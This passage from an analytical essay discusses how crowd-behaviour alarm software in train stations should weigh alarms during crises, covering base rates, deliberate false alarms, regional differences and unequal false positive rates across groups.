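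Waiting before responding to an alarm is a possible middle course. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is too costly when attackers are rare and that ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and it proposes rules for how long to wait. This could work for a suspicious login, but in a station, waiting for more evidence before sending armed police makes sense only if someone is already on the way to help.

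### Objections to separate crisis rates

Even when a crowd is fleeing a gunman, the chance that any one person in it is hostile remains small. If hostile windows became ten times as common as on the ordinary day, or 100 in 10,000, precision in the disaster would still be only about 3%. This addresses the most serious objection to giving alarms less weight in a crisis. Attacks cause many of these crises, so the model might seem to discount alarms at the worst time.

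The relative harm of the two errors also changes. During a confirmed attack, failing to stop the attacker might be 200 times as bad as confronting a harmless person, which would lower the threshold to 0.5%, and every disaster alarm would then pass. But police can't confront people in 3,012 windows, and trying would frighten the crowd and delay the search. A witness's description of the attacker would be far more useful than a list of everyone who ran. The right response to a likely attack is to raise the alert for the whole place and look for better evidence about individuals.

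A false crisis signal could also lower vigilance. Someone planning an attack might set off a fire alarm so that staff discount the camera alerts that follow. The risk is real because one person can move a crowd. Barr and colleagues list a deliberate scare at a Manchester shopping centre in 2019 and a 2017 case at Euston station in which a boy pressed an escalator's emergency stop button and may have shouted something. Axelsson notes an old rule among security experts that an intruder should strike during a site's working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

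A crisis signal should change how much weight the software gives to alarms about running or gathering, but not to alerts for a visible gun, whose false positive rate may barely depend on how fast people move. This assumption needs testing, because the software could mistake raised phones and rescue tools for guns. The crisis signal should also expire unless a second source confirms it. If the fire bell rings but nobody moves, the software should return to its ordinary base rates, because harmless people still look the same as they did before the bell.

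Rates also differ between places. London had 19 of the 26 false alarms with running and Manchester had four, but London has far more people and stations. Researchers would need to know how many people pass through each place to turn these counts into rates. Northern Ireland is harder to interpret. Police there recorded 363 hoax bomb alerts in 2010 and 339 in 2011, and Barr and colleagues suggest that people, or journalists, may have got used to them. A classifier at a Belfast station shouldn't use London's figures.

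In most towns, a purely local rate would be no better than a national one. Liverpool had one such incident in ten years, which is too few to calculate a rate from. A sensible compromise is to start with the national figure and move away from it only as local evidence builds up. Local drills are more useful, since each yields thousands of windows for estimating the false positive rate.

Finally, a single assumed rate can hide unequal errors between groups. In the example, the 30% false positive rate could be an average of 27% for nine-tenths of the crowd and 57% for the remaining tenth. The smaller group might be people who don't understand the announcements and so turn back, hesitate or follow others late. If hostility is equally rare in both groups, the classifier would wrongly flag people in the smaller group about twice as often.

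Giving each group its own base rate of hostility would be a poor solution. The figures would probably come from arrests, which partly reflect whom the police chose to stop, and the software would then treat harmless members of a heavily policed group as more suspicious. However, operators should measure each group's false positive rate in drills that include wheelchair users, families with small children and people who speak other languages. If one group's rate is much higher, the developer should change what the detector measures or stop using that alarm in a crisis.
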